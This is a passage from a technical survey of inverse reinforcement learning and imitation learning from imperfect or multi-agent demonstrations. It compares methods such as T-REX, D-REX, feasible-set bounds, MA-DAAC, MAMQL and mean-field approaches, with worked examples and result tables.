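The discriminator also needs examples of bad demonstrations, but nobody has labelled any. Tangkaratt and colleagues use the classifier's own predictions as pseudo-labels for moves that are likely to be bad. They train two classifiers on different parts of the data and have each label examples for the other, so that neither simply reinforces its own mistakes.

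This approach replaces confidence labels with the assumption that most demonstrations are good. That is often reasonable for random slips, but with consistent misjudgements, a majority over the whole recording may not be enough. A player who is right 90% of the time overall could still be wrong every time in one kind of position, and nothing in the data for that position would mark the move as a mistake.

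### Restoring damaged recordings

Chen, Yong and Sun use a two-stage method to try to recover the information in noisy demonstrations, most of which weighting would discard. They assume that each recorded state and each recorded action has a small, independent chance of containing random noise, as might happen with faulty sensors or unsteady motors.

The first stage filters the data. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, learns what typical states look like, and another does the same for actions. The method then gives each item an outlier score by comparing how densely the compressed examples cluster around it and around its neighbours. Chen and colleagues don't rely on reconstruction error alone because that might discard rare but essential actions, such as closing a gripper at the right moment. The method labels the half of the data with the lower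 outlier scores as clean and the other half as noisy.

The second stage uses two diffusion models to repair the half of the data labelled noisy. Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data. One model restores an action using the state in which it occurred, and the other restores a state using its action. Other networks estimate how much noise to remove. A standard imitation method then trains on the clean and restored data together.

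Chen and colleagues report that this method beat existing ones on every task they tried, which covered robot arms, a robotic hand and locomotion. Its advantage held for several kinds of noise, including biased noise and mixtures from several sources. It also worked with three ways of learning a policy from the repaired data.

The fixed split assumes that at least half the data are clean. If only 10% are noisy, at least four-fifths of the items sent for repair are already clean, so the result depends on the diffusion models leaving good data nearly unchanged. If 60% are noisy, at least a fifth of the supposedly clean half is noisy, and the models learn from those noisy items.

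The filter also doesn't take into account the state in which an action occurred. It can detect a motor command far outside the normal range, but not a player's mistaken move north instead of west, because moving north is a normal action. In games, the method is therefore better suited to errors in recording and control than to poor decisions. It also produces a policy rather than a reward, so it could serve as preparation for inverse reinforcement learning but doesn't replace it.

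### Exploring beyond the demonstrations

Imitation Learning with Double Exploration (ILDE), by Zhao and colleagues, leaves the demonstrations unchanged but encourages the learner to depart from them. It assumes that the expert's return is high but possibly suboptimal. It adds two bonuses to a GAIL-style reward. The first rewards the learner for trying states and actions it has rarely visited, which gives the discriminator more varied data. The second is a curiosity bonus, which is larger when a model trained on the demonstrations predicts the next state wrongly.

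In the theoretical version, the learner minimises

expert's return − learner's return − λ × curiosity bonus,

under whichever reward makes the expert look best by comparison. Without the last term, the solution is to copy the expert. With it, the best policy differs from the expert's, so the learner no longer has to reproduce every mistake. Zhao and colleagues prove that the learner's average regret on this objective shrinks as training continues. They also report better-than-expert scores on Atari games and simulated robots, with fewer demonstrations than earlier work needed.

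The proof concerns the combined objective rather than the true reward, and the two can conflict. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the curiosity bonus may lead the agent to pursue something the demonstrations don't imply. Unfamiliar situations aren't necessarily good. A mostly competent player's rare moves are disproportionately mistakes, and a model trained on a recording of that player may predict the consequences of those moves worst. The bonus could then increase the reward for some of those mistakes. It is more likely to help in video games, where a player often has to survive and score to see anything new.

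ILDE's noise test varies the rate of random actions from 1% to 50%, a wider range than the 5% to 20% in Wang and Klabjan's experiment. But it covers only one Atari game, BeamRider, so it can't establish how a bonus that depends on the link between novelty and score would perform elsewhere.

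## Learning from several demonstrators of different quality

Comparing demonstrators of different quality is a more direct way to find behaviour better than theirs than adding a novelty bonus. Suppose two people choose repeatedly between the squares worth 1 and 0. One takes the square worth 0 60% of the time, and the other takes it 80% of the time. From either record, or from both pooled, a softmax observer would conclude that the square worth 0 is the better one. If the observer also learns that the first person scores higher, it would conclude the opposite, because the two people differ only in how often they take each square, and the first person takes the square worth 1 more often.

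An observer can learn from two demonstrators even if neither is good, but it needs to know something about their relative quality, in the form of a ranking, an estimate or a numerical bound.

### Rewards from ranked runs

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use rankings. In their method, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), the user lists recorded runs from worst to best, and a neural network learns a reward for each state so that better runs have higher totals. If the network's totals for runs i and j are Jᵢ and Jⱼ, the model's probability that j is the better run is

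P(j better than i) = exp(Jⱼ) / [exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)].

Training maximises the logarithm of this probability over pairs of runs ranked in the list. The formula is the softmax choice model again, but here it describes the ranker's errors rather than the player's. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward.

Suppose one run has 8 good choices out of 20 and a lower-ranked run has 4. Their totals differ by four times the difference in reward between the squares. A constant reward gives the correct ranking a probability of one half, and any reward that favours the better square gives it a higher probability. If the ranker is never wrong, a larger difference in reward always fits better, so we can learn from the rankings which square is better but not by how much. If the ranker gets 15% of such pairs wrong, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.85/0.15)/4,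 or about 0.43, which depends partly on the ranker's reliability.

T-REX gets more training data from a few runs by comparing short excerpts and labelling each pair according to the ranking of the complete runs. Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor run can contain a good stretch.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on demonstrations from partly trained reinforcement learning agents. On two simulated robots, T-REX outperformed the demonstrations at every quality level tested, but on a third it sometimes did worse than its best demonstration. It beat the best of its 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games. GAIL received ten runs from the agent that produced the best demonstration, but did not beat that demonstration in any of the eight games.

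T-REX tolerated some bad rankings. On one of the robots, performance did not drop much until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. Paid workers also watched pairs of Atari runs and chose the one they thought was better. Their majority choices were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. Ranking the robots' runs in the order the agent produced them during training also worked, since the agent mostly improved with practice.

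### Rankings made by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a ranker. Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), makes its own ranked runs:

1. Train a policy by behavioural cloning on unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the cloned policy at several noise levels, replacing each action with a random one with probability epsilon.
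3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy first.
4. Apply T-REX to these rankings.

In the two-square example, a clone that errs 10% of the time errs 30% of the time at epsilon = 0.5 and 50% at epsilon = 1, so D-REX's rankings are correct and it infers a higher reward for the better square. A clone that errs 60% of the time improves as noise is added, so both the rankings and the inferred reward are backwards. D-REX would fail on either person from the start of this section because its rankings rely only on the assumption that noise makes play worse, with no outside information about quality. T-REX could succeed with a correct ranking of the two.

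Brown and colleagues found that performance in their tasks fell almost steadily as noise increased, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this may not hold in more complex domains. Even where the trend holds on average, it can hide a consistent misjudgement. Suppose a player chooses correctly in nine positions and always wrongly in a tenth. Noise worsens the player's overall results but makes the correct move in the tenth position more common, so the network may learn that this move is bad.

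The table gives scores for the seven Atari games in both papers. The two methods were trained on different demonstrations, so the scores don't show which is better.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
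| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

All the learners' scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower. The Q\*bert scores are weak evidence that the methods inferred the demonstrators' aim, because T-REX found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge and D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In Hero, the eighth game in the T-REX experiment, the policy scored zero, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration.

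Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove a condition that guarantees a better policy than the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's shortfall from optimal return must exceed

(largest difference in feature counts) + 2 × (largest reward error in any state) / (1 − γ).

Here the reward is a weighted sum of state features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The feature counts are discounted totals, and the first term compares the learned policy's counts with those of an optimal policy. A reward error of up to 0.01 per state adds 0.2 to the threshold at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.99. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat, provided the inferred reward is accurate, but checking the condition requires knowing the true reward.

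### Estimating who is skilled

Other methods estimate the demonstrators' quality from the demonstrations themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes one family of these methods, which includes Beliaev and Pedarsani's 2025 method. In these methods, the demonstrators share one reward, but each has their own level of noise or confidence. Fitting these levels along with the reward gives reliable demonstrators more influence.

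In the recordings described earlier, half the people err 2% of the time and half err 38% of the time. If the difference in reward is 1, the softmax temperatures that fit the two groups are about 0.26 and 2.04. When the observer has little idea which option is better in a new choice, one decision by a careful person counts about as much as eight by careless people, whereas pooling would give every decision equal weight.

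The model's weakness is that it judges skill by consistency. Suppose one person takes the better of two squares 90% of the time and another always takes the worse one. The observer can treat the first as skilled and the second as random, or the reverse. After ten choices each, the reverse explanation is about 26 times as likely because the second person's choices are perfectly consistent, so the observer would learn from the wrong person.

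*Imitating the Imperfect* also infers different levels of expertise from mixed recordings, without needing many human rankings or D-REX's assumption about noise.

### Intersecting declared bounds

Kim and colleagues require a declared bound εₖ on how much return each demonstrator k loses compared with optimal play, instead of a ranking or an error model. The observer keeps every reward consistent with all the bounds.

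Write dₖ(s, a) for demonstrator k's occupancy measure, scaled so that its entries are shares of time that add up to 1. The return is then r · dₖ, the sum of each reward multiplied by its share. The shortfall is

SubOpt(r, dₖ) = (highest r · d that any policy can achieve) − r · dₖ,

and the feasible reward set is

{ r ≥ 0, entries of r sum to 1, and SubOpt(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k }.

This is the performance gap from earlier sections, but bounded instead of minimised. Fixing the sum of the rewards prevents the observer from satisfying a bound by shrinking them all.

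The set is easy to compute with a standard linear-programming solver because all its conditions are linear. The observer introduces one unknown, V(s), for each state s and requires it to be at least r(s, a) plus the discounted average value of the next state, for every action a. The average of V over the starting states, multiplied by 1 − γ, is then at least the best achievable return. Each demonstrator k adds one inequality, which requires this scaled average minus r · dₖ to be at most εₖ.

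In the two-square example, the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, so only their difference Δ is unknown. Δ can range from −1 to 1, and its true value is 1. A demonstrator with error rate e loses eΔ if Δ is positive and (1 − e)|Δ| if Δ is negative, and the bound limits both losses.

| Error rate | Declared bound | Lowest Δ allowed | Highest Δ allowed | True reward allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
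| 10% | 0.1 | −1/9 | 1 | Yes |
| 1% | 0.01 | −1/99 | 1 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.2 | −2/9 | 1 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.05 | −1/18 | 0.5 | No |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

When the bounds are accurate, a better demonstrator rules out more of the wrong rewards. Adding the 1% demonstrator to the 10% one moves the lower end of the allowed range from −1/9 to −1/99. The true reward stays within that range even though both demonstrators make mistakes.

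The set also avoids a softmax likelihood's false confidence about the size of rewards. The epsilon-greedy demonstrator, for example, errs 10% of the time both when a mistake loses little reward and when it loses a lot. If the two choices alternate, the average loss is 0.05 however the total reward is divided between them. An accurate bound of 0.05 is therefore compatible with any such division, whereas the softmax likelihood would imply that the stakes are equal.

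### Choosing one reward from the set

Equal rewards satisfy every bound, so an observer who needs a single reward must add a selection rule. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be much worse. If the baseline chooses between the squares at random, this difference is

(0.5 − average error rate) × Δ.

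With the 10% and 1% demonstrators, the rule selects Δ = 1, the true reward. If the average error rate is above 50%, it selects the lowest value in the set, and a policy trained on that reward always takes the worse square.

That happens with the two people who err 60% and 80% of the time. Accurate bounds of 0.6 and 0.8 don't rule out any reward, because an upper bound on someone's losses doesn't imply that the losses are large. The selection rule then picks Δ = −1.

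Kim and colleagues allow extra constraints stating that demonstrator i must outperform demonstrator j by at least a set amount. The better demonstrator takes the good square 20 percentage points more often, so requiring a lead of at least 0.1 means 0.2Δ ≥ 0.1, or Δ ≥ 0.5. This would rule out the equal rewards and all the wrong orders. They also propose a penalty that stops actions no demonstrator took from appearing optimal.

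### When a bound is too tight

In the last two rows of the two-square table, the bound is smaller than the demonstrator's real loss. With a bound of 0.05, the true reward is outside the set, and the selection rule returns half the true difference. With a bound of zero, only equal rewards remain, as with the original quadratic program.

The observer again gets no warning, because the set is never empty. More data doesn't help either, because intersection enforces every declared bound. One demonstrator who always takes the worse square but has a declared bound of 0.1 limits Δ to at most 0.1, even if the dataset also includes a hundred near-perfect demonstrators. Under a likelihood, the hundred would outweigh the one.

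Overstating a bound is safer, since it only leaves more rewards in the set. Kim and colleagues suggest that users who don't know the bounds start with mild ones and tighten them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on validation data, but they acknowledge that better ways to choose the bounds are needed. Measuring performance also requires some independent evidence of what the demonstrators wanted, which the observer often lacks.

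### What the theorems guarantee

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the intersection, and Kim and colleagues' shrinkage theorem gives a condition under which it becomes strictly smaller. The intersection shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/Z, where Z is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time that the new one spends on other pairs.

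To prove this, they spread the reward equally over the Z visited pairs and give nothing to the rest. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, so the reward was in the old set. The new demonstrator loses α/Z under it, which rules the reward out if the bound is lower than α/Z. With 50 visited pairs and 20% of the new demonstrator's time spent elsewhere, the bound must be below 0.004 to rule it out.

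The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The 1% demonstrator visits no new squares, so α is zero, but it still narrows the set. In an exact version of the theorem, the set shrinks if and only if some reward in it makes the new demonstrator's loss exceed the new bound. Here, at Δ = −1/9, the loss is 0.11, which exceeds the bound of 0.01.

The two recovery theorems limit how wrong the remaining rewards can be. They bound how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any of these rewards, assuming the declared bounds haven't excluded the rewards the observer wants to recover. For the two-square demonstrators, the largest shortfalls are 1/9 and 1/99.

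One theorem limits the worst case when a demonstrator, or a mixture of demonstrators, is close to optimal. The limit is the sum of the absolute differences between the demonstrator's or mixture's time shares and the optimal ones, plus its declared bound. This gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for the 10% demonstrator and 0.03 for the 1% demonstrator, both about three times the actual worst case.

The other theorem is meant for datasets without a near-optimal demonstrator. Let δ be the error that the observer will accept. For every reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, there must be a demonstrator and a correct reference reward r′ such that:

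* the demonstrator's loss under r′ is within δ of its declared bound;
* the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under r̃ than under r′.

Under r̃, the demonstrator then does worse than the optimal policy by more than εₖ − δ, and the optimal policy itself loses more than δ. The demonstrator's total loss exceeds its bound of εₖ, so r̃ is not in the set.

This condition is stricter than it appears. If a reward puts all its weight on an action the optimal policy never takes, the optimal policy earns nothing under that reward and can't outperform any demonstrator, so no demonstrator meets the second requirement. The theorem can therefore give a small δ only if no policy can take such actions often. In the two-square example, the smallest δ it can give is 1, which guarantees nothing.

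Complementary demonstrators can still narrow the set when the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose ten equally important choices come up equally often, and each of ten demonstrators is always wrong about a different one. With accurate bounds, any one of them leaves the worst case at 0.1, no better than having no data, but all ten together reduce it to about 0.011. If each demonstrator were right about one choice and wrong about the other nine, all ten together would still leave it at 0.1.

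### Where softmax and ranking estimators keep a constant error

Kim and colleagues also prove that softmax and ranking estimators can still have a large error on datasets where the paper's first recovery bound is arbitrarily small.

The softmax example has one nearly perfect demonstrator and many who always take the worse of two actions. The bad demonstrators have a declared bound of 1, which excludes nothing, so they don't affect the feasible set. The softmax estimator gives them a high temperature, but each still adds a little evidence for the worse action, and enough of them outweigh the good demonstrator. The proof covers temperatures fixed in advance from the declared bounds, so it doesn't directly apply to methods that estimate expertise from the data.

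The feasible set doesn't fully solve this problem either. With a random baseline, the selection rule would pick the lowest Δ in the set, because the average demonstrator is wrong. If the good demonstrator errs 1% of the time, that Δ is −1/99. The error is tiny by Kim and colleagues' measure, but a policy trained on this reward takes the worse action every time.

The ranking example has three actions: best, middling and worst. The dataset ranks the best demonstrator above the worst and two nearly middling demonstrators above the worst, but it never compares the best with the middling ones. The total reward is fixed, and two of the three comparisons favour the middling action, so the estimator gives that action all the reward. Adding the two missing comparisons would move all the reward to the best action. The feasible-set method also has an advantage here, because it is given the best demonstrator's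 declared bound of zero, which means that this demonstrator is optimal.

### Tests in a grid world and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that teleport a player who chooses to enter. Each demonstrator planned as if the portals it didn't know about didn't exist. In one case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each knew only one portal. Each demonstrator contributed 100 runs of 40 steps.

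The baseline was a maximum-entropy estimator, which assumes softmax choices. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under each inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, one | Feasible set, twenty | Softmax, one | Softmax, twenty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each knows more than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

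The second row is more interesting because no demonstrator was close to optimal. Both methods used the same settings for every demonstrator, a bound of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, so neither had information about which demonstrators were better. The feasible-set method improved as the demonstrators covered more portals, while the softmax estimator hardly changed.

Kim and colleagues attribute this result to their coverage theorem, but its condition can't hold here for a small δ. Choosing to enter a portal on an ordinary square leaves the player in place, and a policy could spend about 60% of its discounted time staying in place this way near the centre. The theorem therefore can't give a bound below about 0.6. It also bounds the worst reward in the set, whereas the experiment measures the one picked by the selection rule. Kim and colleagues don't report results for the selection rule without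 the bounds, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

The fixed temperature of 1 may also have weakened the baseline. The rewards sum to 1 over 2,000 state–action pairs, an average of 0.0005 each, so many differences in value may be too small to affect choices much at that temperature.

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. After the model was trained on 2,000 tasks, the researchers checked how often it scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Giving every answer the same reward would achieve 50%.

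The feasible-set method averaged 70.2% over ten runs. Its score rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. The softmax baseline averaged 32.3%, which is below chance. This isn't surprising, because it learned from demonstrators who wrote "unknown" most of the time.

The selection rule had a large advantage in this test because its baseline answer replaced every tool name with "unknown", the same mistake the demonstrators made. Subtracting that baseline cancels most of the mistakes and leaves the correct calls. The softmax estimator was given no such example of bad behaviour. The experiment shows that the method can work with a neural network when a suitable baseline is available, but it is weak evidence for the bounds.

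### When one expert is optimal

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, had earlier combined declared bounds with demonstrations from an optimal expert. Their example is a racing team that records professionals, test drivers and beginners. The recordings of the weaker drivers help the team narrow down what the professionals are trying to achieve.

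The expert shows which square is better, and the weaker drivers limit how much better it can be. If an optimal expert always takes the first square, then Δ can't be negative. If a second demonstrator always takes the other square and loses at most 0.3, then Δ can't exceed 0.3. In Kim and colleagues' setting, no expert shows which square is better, so the bounds have to provide both kinds of information.

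A suboptimal demonstrator is most informative if it behaves very differently from the expert but loses little reward. It adds nothing if it copies the expert, or if the bound on its loss is as large as the greatest possible loss. Poiani and colleagues require the bound to hold from every starting state, whereas Kim and colleagues apply it to the average over starting states.

Poiani and colleagues prove that adding suboptimal experts to the optimal one never reduces the data needed to learn the feasible set, and can greatly increase it if the suboptimal experts act very randomly. The paper's simple algorithm, which samples every state and action equally often, uses close to the minimum amount of data when the suboptimal experts are good enough.

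### Feasible rewards in games

Even perfect demonstrations leave more ambiguity in a game, because a game can have several equilibria with different values. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hunting stag together is best for both, but a hunter who expects the other to choose hare should choose hare too.

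Suppose the observer sees both hunters choose stag. The equilibrium condition requires only that neither would have gained by switching to hare alone. It does not constrain a hunter's payoff when the other chooses hare. The feasible set therefore includes games in which stag is always the better choice, and others in which one hunter choosing stag and the other hare is also an equilibrium. All of these games fit the observation, but they predict different behaviour if one hunter changes strategy.

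Much of this ambiguity would disappear if the reward had to explain every equilibrium of the original game, but the observer would have to know them all, and computing even one can be intractable. Freihaut and Ramponi instead assume that players receive a bonus for randomness, so the frequency of each action gives information about its payoff. In their Stag Hunt example, the observer can infer how much each hunter gains by matching the other's choice, but not the individual payoffs.

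They present the resulting equilibrium as unique, but whether it is depends on how randomly the players act. In the game where two players each earn 1 by choosing the same side, softmax players with a temperature below 0.5 have three equilibria. Demonstrations from one equilibrium don't show how the players behave in the other two.

Freihaut and Ramponi also show that a player's policy reveals only the average reward for each action, weighted by how often the opponent plays each reply, and many different payoff tables have the same averages. If the reward in a zero-sum game is the sum of one term for each player's action, the terms can be recovered up to a constant. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't have this form, because the value of paper depends on what the opponent plays.

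Rare actions also make learning harder. The number of samples in Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so halving that probability multiplies the number by 16. Because skilled players rarely make bad moves, the values of the worst moves are the hardest to estimate.

All these results assume demonstrators in equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi don't include declared bounds on suboptimality, and Kim and colleagues don't treat games. The two approaches could be combined by bounding how much each player could gain by deviating from the recorded play, since the gain from any particular deviation is linear in the reward. But the bound would have to specify an opponent, because play that is optimal against one opponent can be a serious error against another.

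## How each approach scales to larger games

A game can become harder to analyse because it has more states, more players, unknown transition probabilities or more than one equilibrium. Each makes a different step harder, so a method that handles one may fail on another. Most of the large-scale results below come from near-optimal demonstrators, so they are evidence of what the methods can compute but not of how well they tolerate mistakes.

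### More states

The Bayesian quadratic program contains the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per state. For the 800-state soccer game, the inverse has 640,000 entries. For the 390,625-state chasing game, it would have about 153 billion, or 1.2 terabytes at eight bytes each. Solving for state values instead avoids the inverse but still leaves millions of constraints.

Sampling from a posterior avoids the constraints but takes many steps. Ramachandran and Amir's bound on the number of steps in their random walk grows with the square of the number of states, so it is about 240,000 times as large for the chasing game as for soccer. In a game, a step may also require computing a new equilibrium instead of a new plan for one agent.

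The decentralised loop's most computationally demanding step is computing a new equilibrium in every round, which is why Wang and Klabjan stopped it after ten rounds. Scoring rewards against every stored pair of policies adds more computation, since 100 rounds involve 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 comparisons.

In Wang and Klabjan's own method, keeping the policies near equilibrium while the reward changes takes the most computation. In the chasing game, the method averaged at most one reward update for every 50 policy steps, and a larger game would probably need more steps between updates. If the policies kept failing the equilibrium check, a run could end having made little use of the demonstrations.

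Discriminator methods don't require listing constraints or solving for an equilibrium, but the learners must keep playing because the discriminator is trained on examples of their current behaviour. The main burden is therefore the number of interactions with the environment, which is a much bigger problem with physical robots than in a fast simulator.

### More players

If each player has 5 actions, two players have 5² = 25 joint actions and ten players have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. Inferring one player's reward at a time avoids part of this growth, since ten players then need only 50 inequalities per state. But computing each action's expected outcome still means averaging over the 5⁹ = 1,953,125 combinations of the other nine players' actions.

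Adversarial methods for several agents usually train critics, networks that estimate each agent's future return from everyone's observations and actions. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (Jeon, Barde and colleagues, 2020) introduces MA-DAAC, which makes it easier to add agents by having them all share parts of one critic. For each agent, an attention mechanism computes a weighted sum of the other agents' features, which can give more weight to the agents that matter at that moment. MA-DAAC also reuses old runs to train both the policies and the discriminators, whereas MA-AIRL needs fresh runs.

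The number of parameters in MA-DAAC grows linearly with the number of agents. Jeon and colleagues say it grows exponentially in the older methods, but those methods give each agent a separate critic that takes inputs from all the agents, which by itself suggests roughly quadratic growth.

The tests of MA-DAAC used 8, 12 and 16 agents. Half were rovers that had to reach destinations they couldn't identify, and half were stationary towers that guided them with messages. MA-DAAC learned about equally fast at all three sizes, while the older methods slowed down as agents were added. The table gives the improvement over MAGAIL, apparently in per cent. "Retrained" refers to new policies trained on the inferred rewards.

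| Agents | Demonstrations | MA-AIRL, imitation | MA-DAAC, imitation | MA-AIRL, retrained | MA-DAAC, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 50 | 21.5 | 46.7 | 25.7 | 54.6 |
| 8 | 200 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 47.9 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 50 | 6.5 | 41.2 | 32.9 | 56.3 |
| 16 | 200 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 26.5 | 48.9 |

With 8 agents and plenty of demonstrations, all three methods imitated about equally well. MA-DAAC's advantage in imitation was largest when demonstrations were scarce. Its rewards were also more useful for retraining in every case, but the retrained policies got worse as the number of agents grew.

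The choice of discriminator mattered more in the larger task. With two or three agents, a joint discriminator worked about as well as separate ones. With eight or more, the joint discriminator learned far more slowly, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to higher variance in its training. Separate discriminators can fail when the reward is based on observations alone. Such a reward can help with transfer to new environments, but it doesn't work for an agent that only sends messages, because the agent's observation stays the same throughout the run and only its actions show whether the messages were right.

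Jeon and colleagues also could not reproduce the high correlations between inferred and true rewards reported for MA-AIRL, possibly because their implementation differed. They found that inferred rewards with a low correlation to the true ones could still lead to expert behaviour, which is another reason not to judge a method by correlation alone.

The demonstrators in these tests were trained policies that always took their most probable action, so the data lacked even the random variation that trained policies normally show.

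### A smaller critic for general-sum games

Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, shrink the critic itself. In MAMQL, each agent's critic assigns a value only to that agent's own actions:

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = the average of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, others' actions) over the others' policies.

With ten players and five actions each, each agent needs 5 values per state instead of 9,765,625. The agent's policy is a softmax over these values, so the method needs neither a discriminator nor a separate policy network. Training raises the rewards that the critic implies for demonstrated actions while holding down its overall value estimates. The implied reward for an action is its Q̄ minus the expected discounted value of the next state. A second network then learns a reward function for each agent so that the reward, averaged over the other agents' actions, matches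 the implied reward.

Computing the expected value of the next state exactly would still require averaging over every combination of the other agents' actions, so Haynam and colleagues use the single next state in the recording instead. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but argue that it becomes acceptable once the learned policies resemble the experts'.

The experiments with MAMQL used three simulated environments. In Gems, two agents earn 1 point for each gem of their own colour and 6 points for each purple gem, but they can collect purple gems only when both are standing on purple gems at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup. In the third environment, four cars cross an intersection, with 2 points for arriving and −4 for a collision. IQ-Learn is the single-agent method that MAMQL extends. The table gives average returns, which are per agent for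 Gems.

| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| IQ-Learn, one agent at a time | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn, joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL nearly matched the experts in two environments and achieved a little over half their return in Overcooked. In Gems, it was the only method that regularly combined shared and individual goals, picking up single-colour gems on the way to the next purple one. It also needed far fewer training episodes (13,000, 4,000 and 10,000 in the three environments) than IQ-Learn with joint actions (45,000, 31,000 and 43,000). MA-AIRL's figure was 100,000 in all three, which looks more like a training limit than convergence. Its very low scores here may be partly due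 to tuning, since it came close to expert returns on the tasks in its original paper.

Haynam and colleagues report a mean squared error between inferred and true rewards that is 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines'. This measure is sensitive to reward scale and potential shaping, so it doesn't establish that the inferred rewards rank policies equally well.

The demonstrations came from trained agents with no added noise. Haynam and colleagues note that human biases may not fit the softmax model. No environment had more than four agents, so the experiments don't show whether the shortcut for the next state still works with ten agents.

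### Replacing the other players with a population

When a game has thousands of similar players, an observer can stop tracking them individually. A mean-field game models them as one representative player and a distribution that gives the share of the population in each state. On a 25-square grid, ten separate players have about 95 trillion joint positions, but the distribution has 25 shares whatever the population size. In a mean-field equilibrium, the representative player's policy is a best response to the distribution, and the distribution is the one that arises when everyone follows that policy.

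The earliest inverse method for these games treated the whole population as a single decision-maker that maximises average reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, show that this is valid only if the players fully cooperate. Suppose drivers choose between a main road that always takes an hour and a short cut that takes x hours when a share x of them use it. In equilibrium they all take the short cut, which then takes an hour, so nobody gains by switching. An even split would reduce the average to 45 minutes. An observer who assumes that the drivers minimise their average time can explain the crowded short cut only by supposing that they dislike the main road at least twice as much as they really do.

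Chen and colleagues' alternative, MFIRL, infers the reward of an individual player who responds to the observed distribution. They report that it recovered rewards better than the population-level method in competitive settings and needed fewer samples for similar results in cooperative ones. But MFIRL assumes that players never act suboptimally.

*Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, relaxes that assumption. Its method, MF-AIRL, builds on an equilibrium with a bonus for randomness. As in AIRL, a discriminator supplies the reward. Computing the population distribution under each candidate reward would be intractable, so MF-AIRL estimates it once from the demonstrations. In simulated tasks with imperfect demonstrations, it recovered rewards better than existing methods.

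This is the most direct evidence of tolerance for errors in very large games, but the model assumes that players rarely make errors that lose them much reward. Errors that are equally common however much reward they lose would therefore distort the inferred reward, as they do in AIRL. Mean-field models also give every player the same policy, so they can't separate careful players from careless ones. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) both use the maximum-entropy approach to errors.

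### Unknown dynamics

The original Bayesian program and Wang and Klabjan's method require the transition probabilities. A board game's written rules supply them, but for traffic an observer would have to estimate them, which risks the large errors described earlier.

Discriminator methods need only to interact with the environment, which supplies the next state. MAMQL can in principle learn from recordings alone, but Haynam and colleagues got better results when the agents could also interact with the environment. Chen and colleagues likewise designed a version of MFIRL for unknown dynamics. These methods avoid having to model the dynamics but create a practical problem, because partly trained agents can't safely practise at a real intersection.

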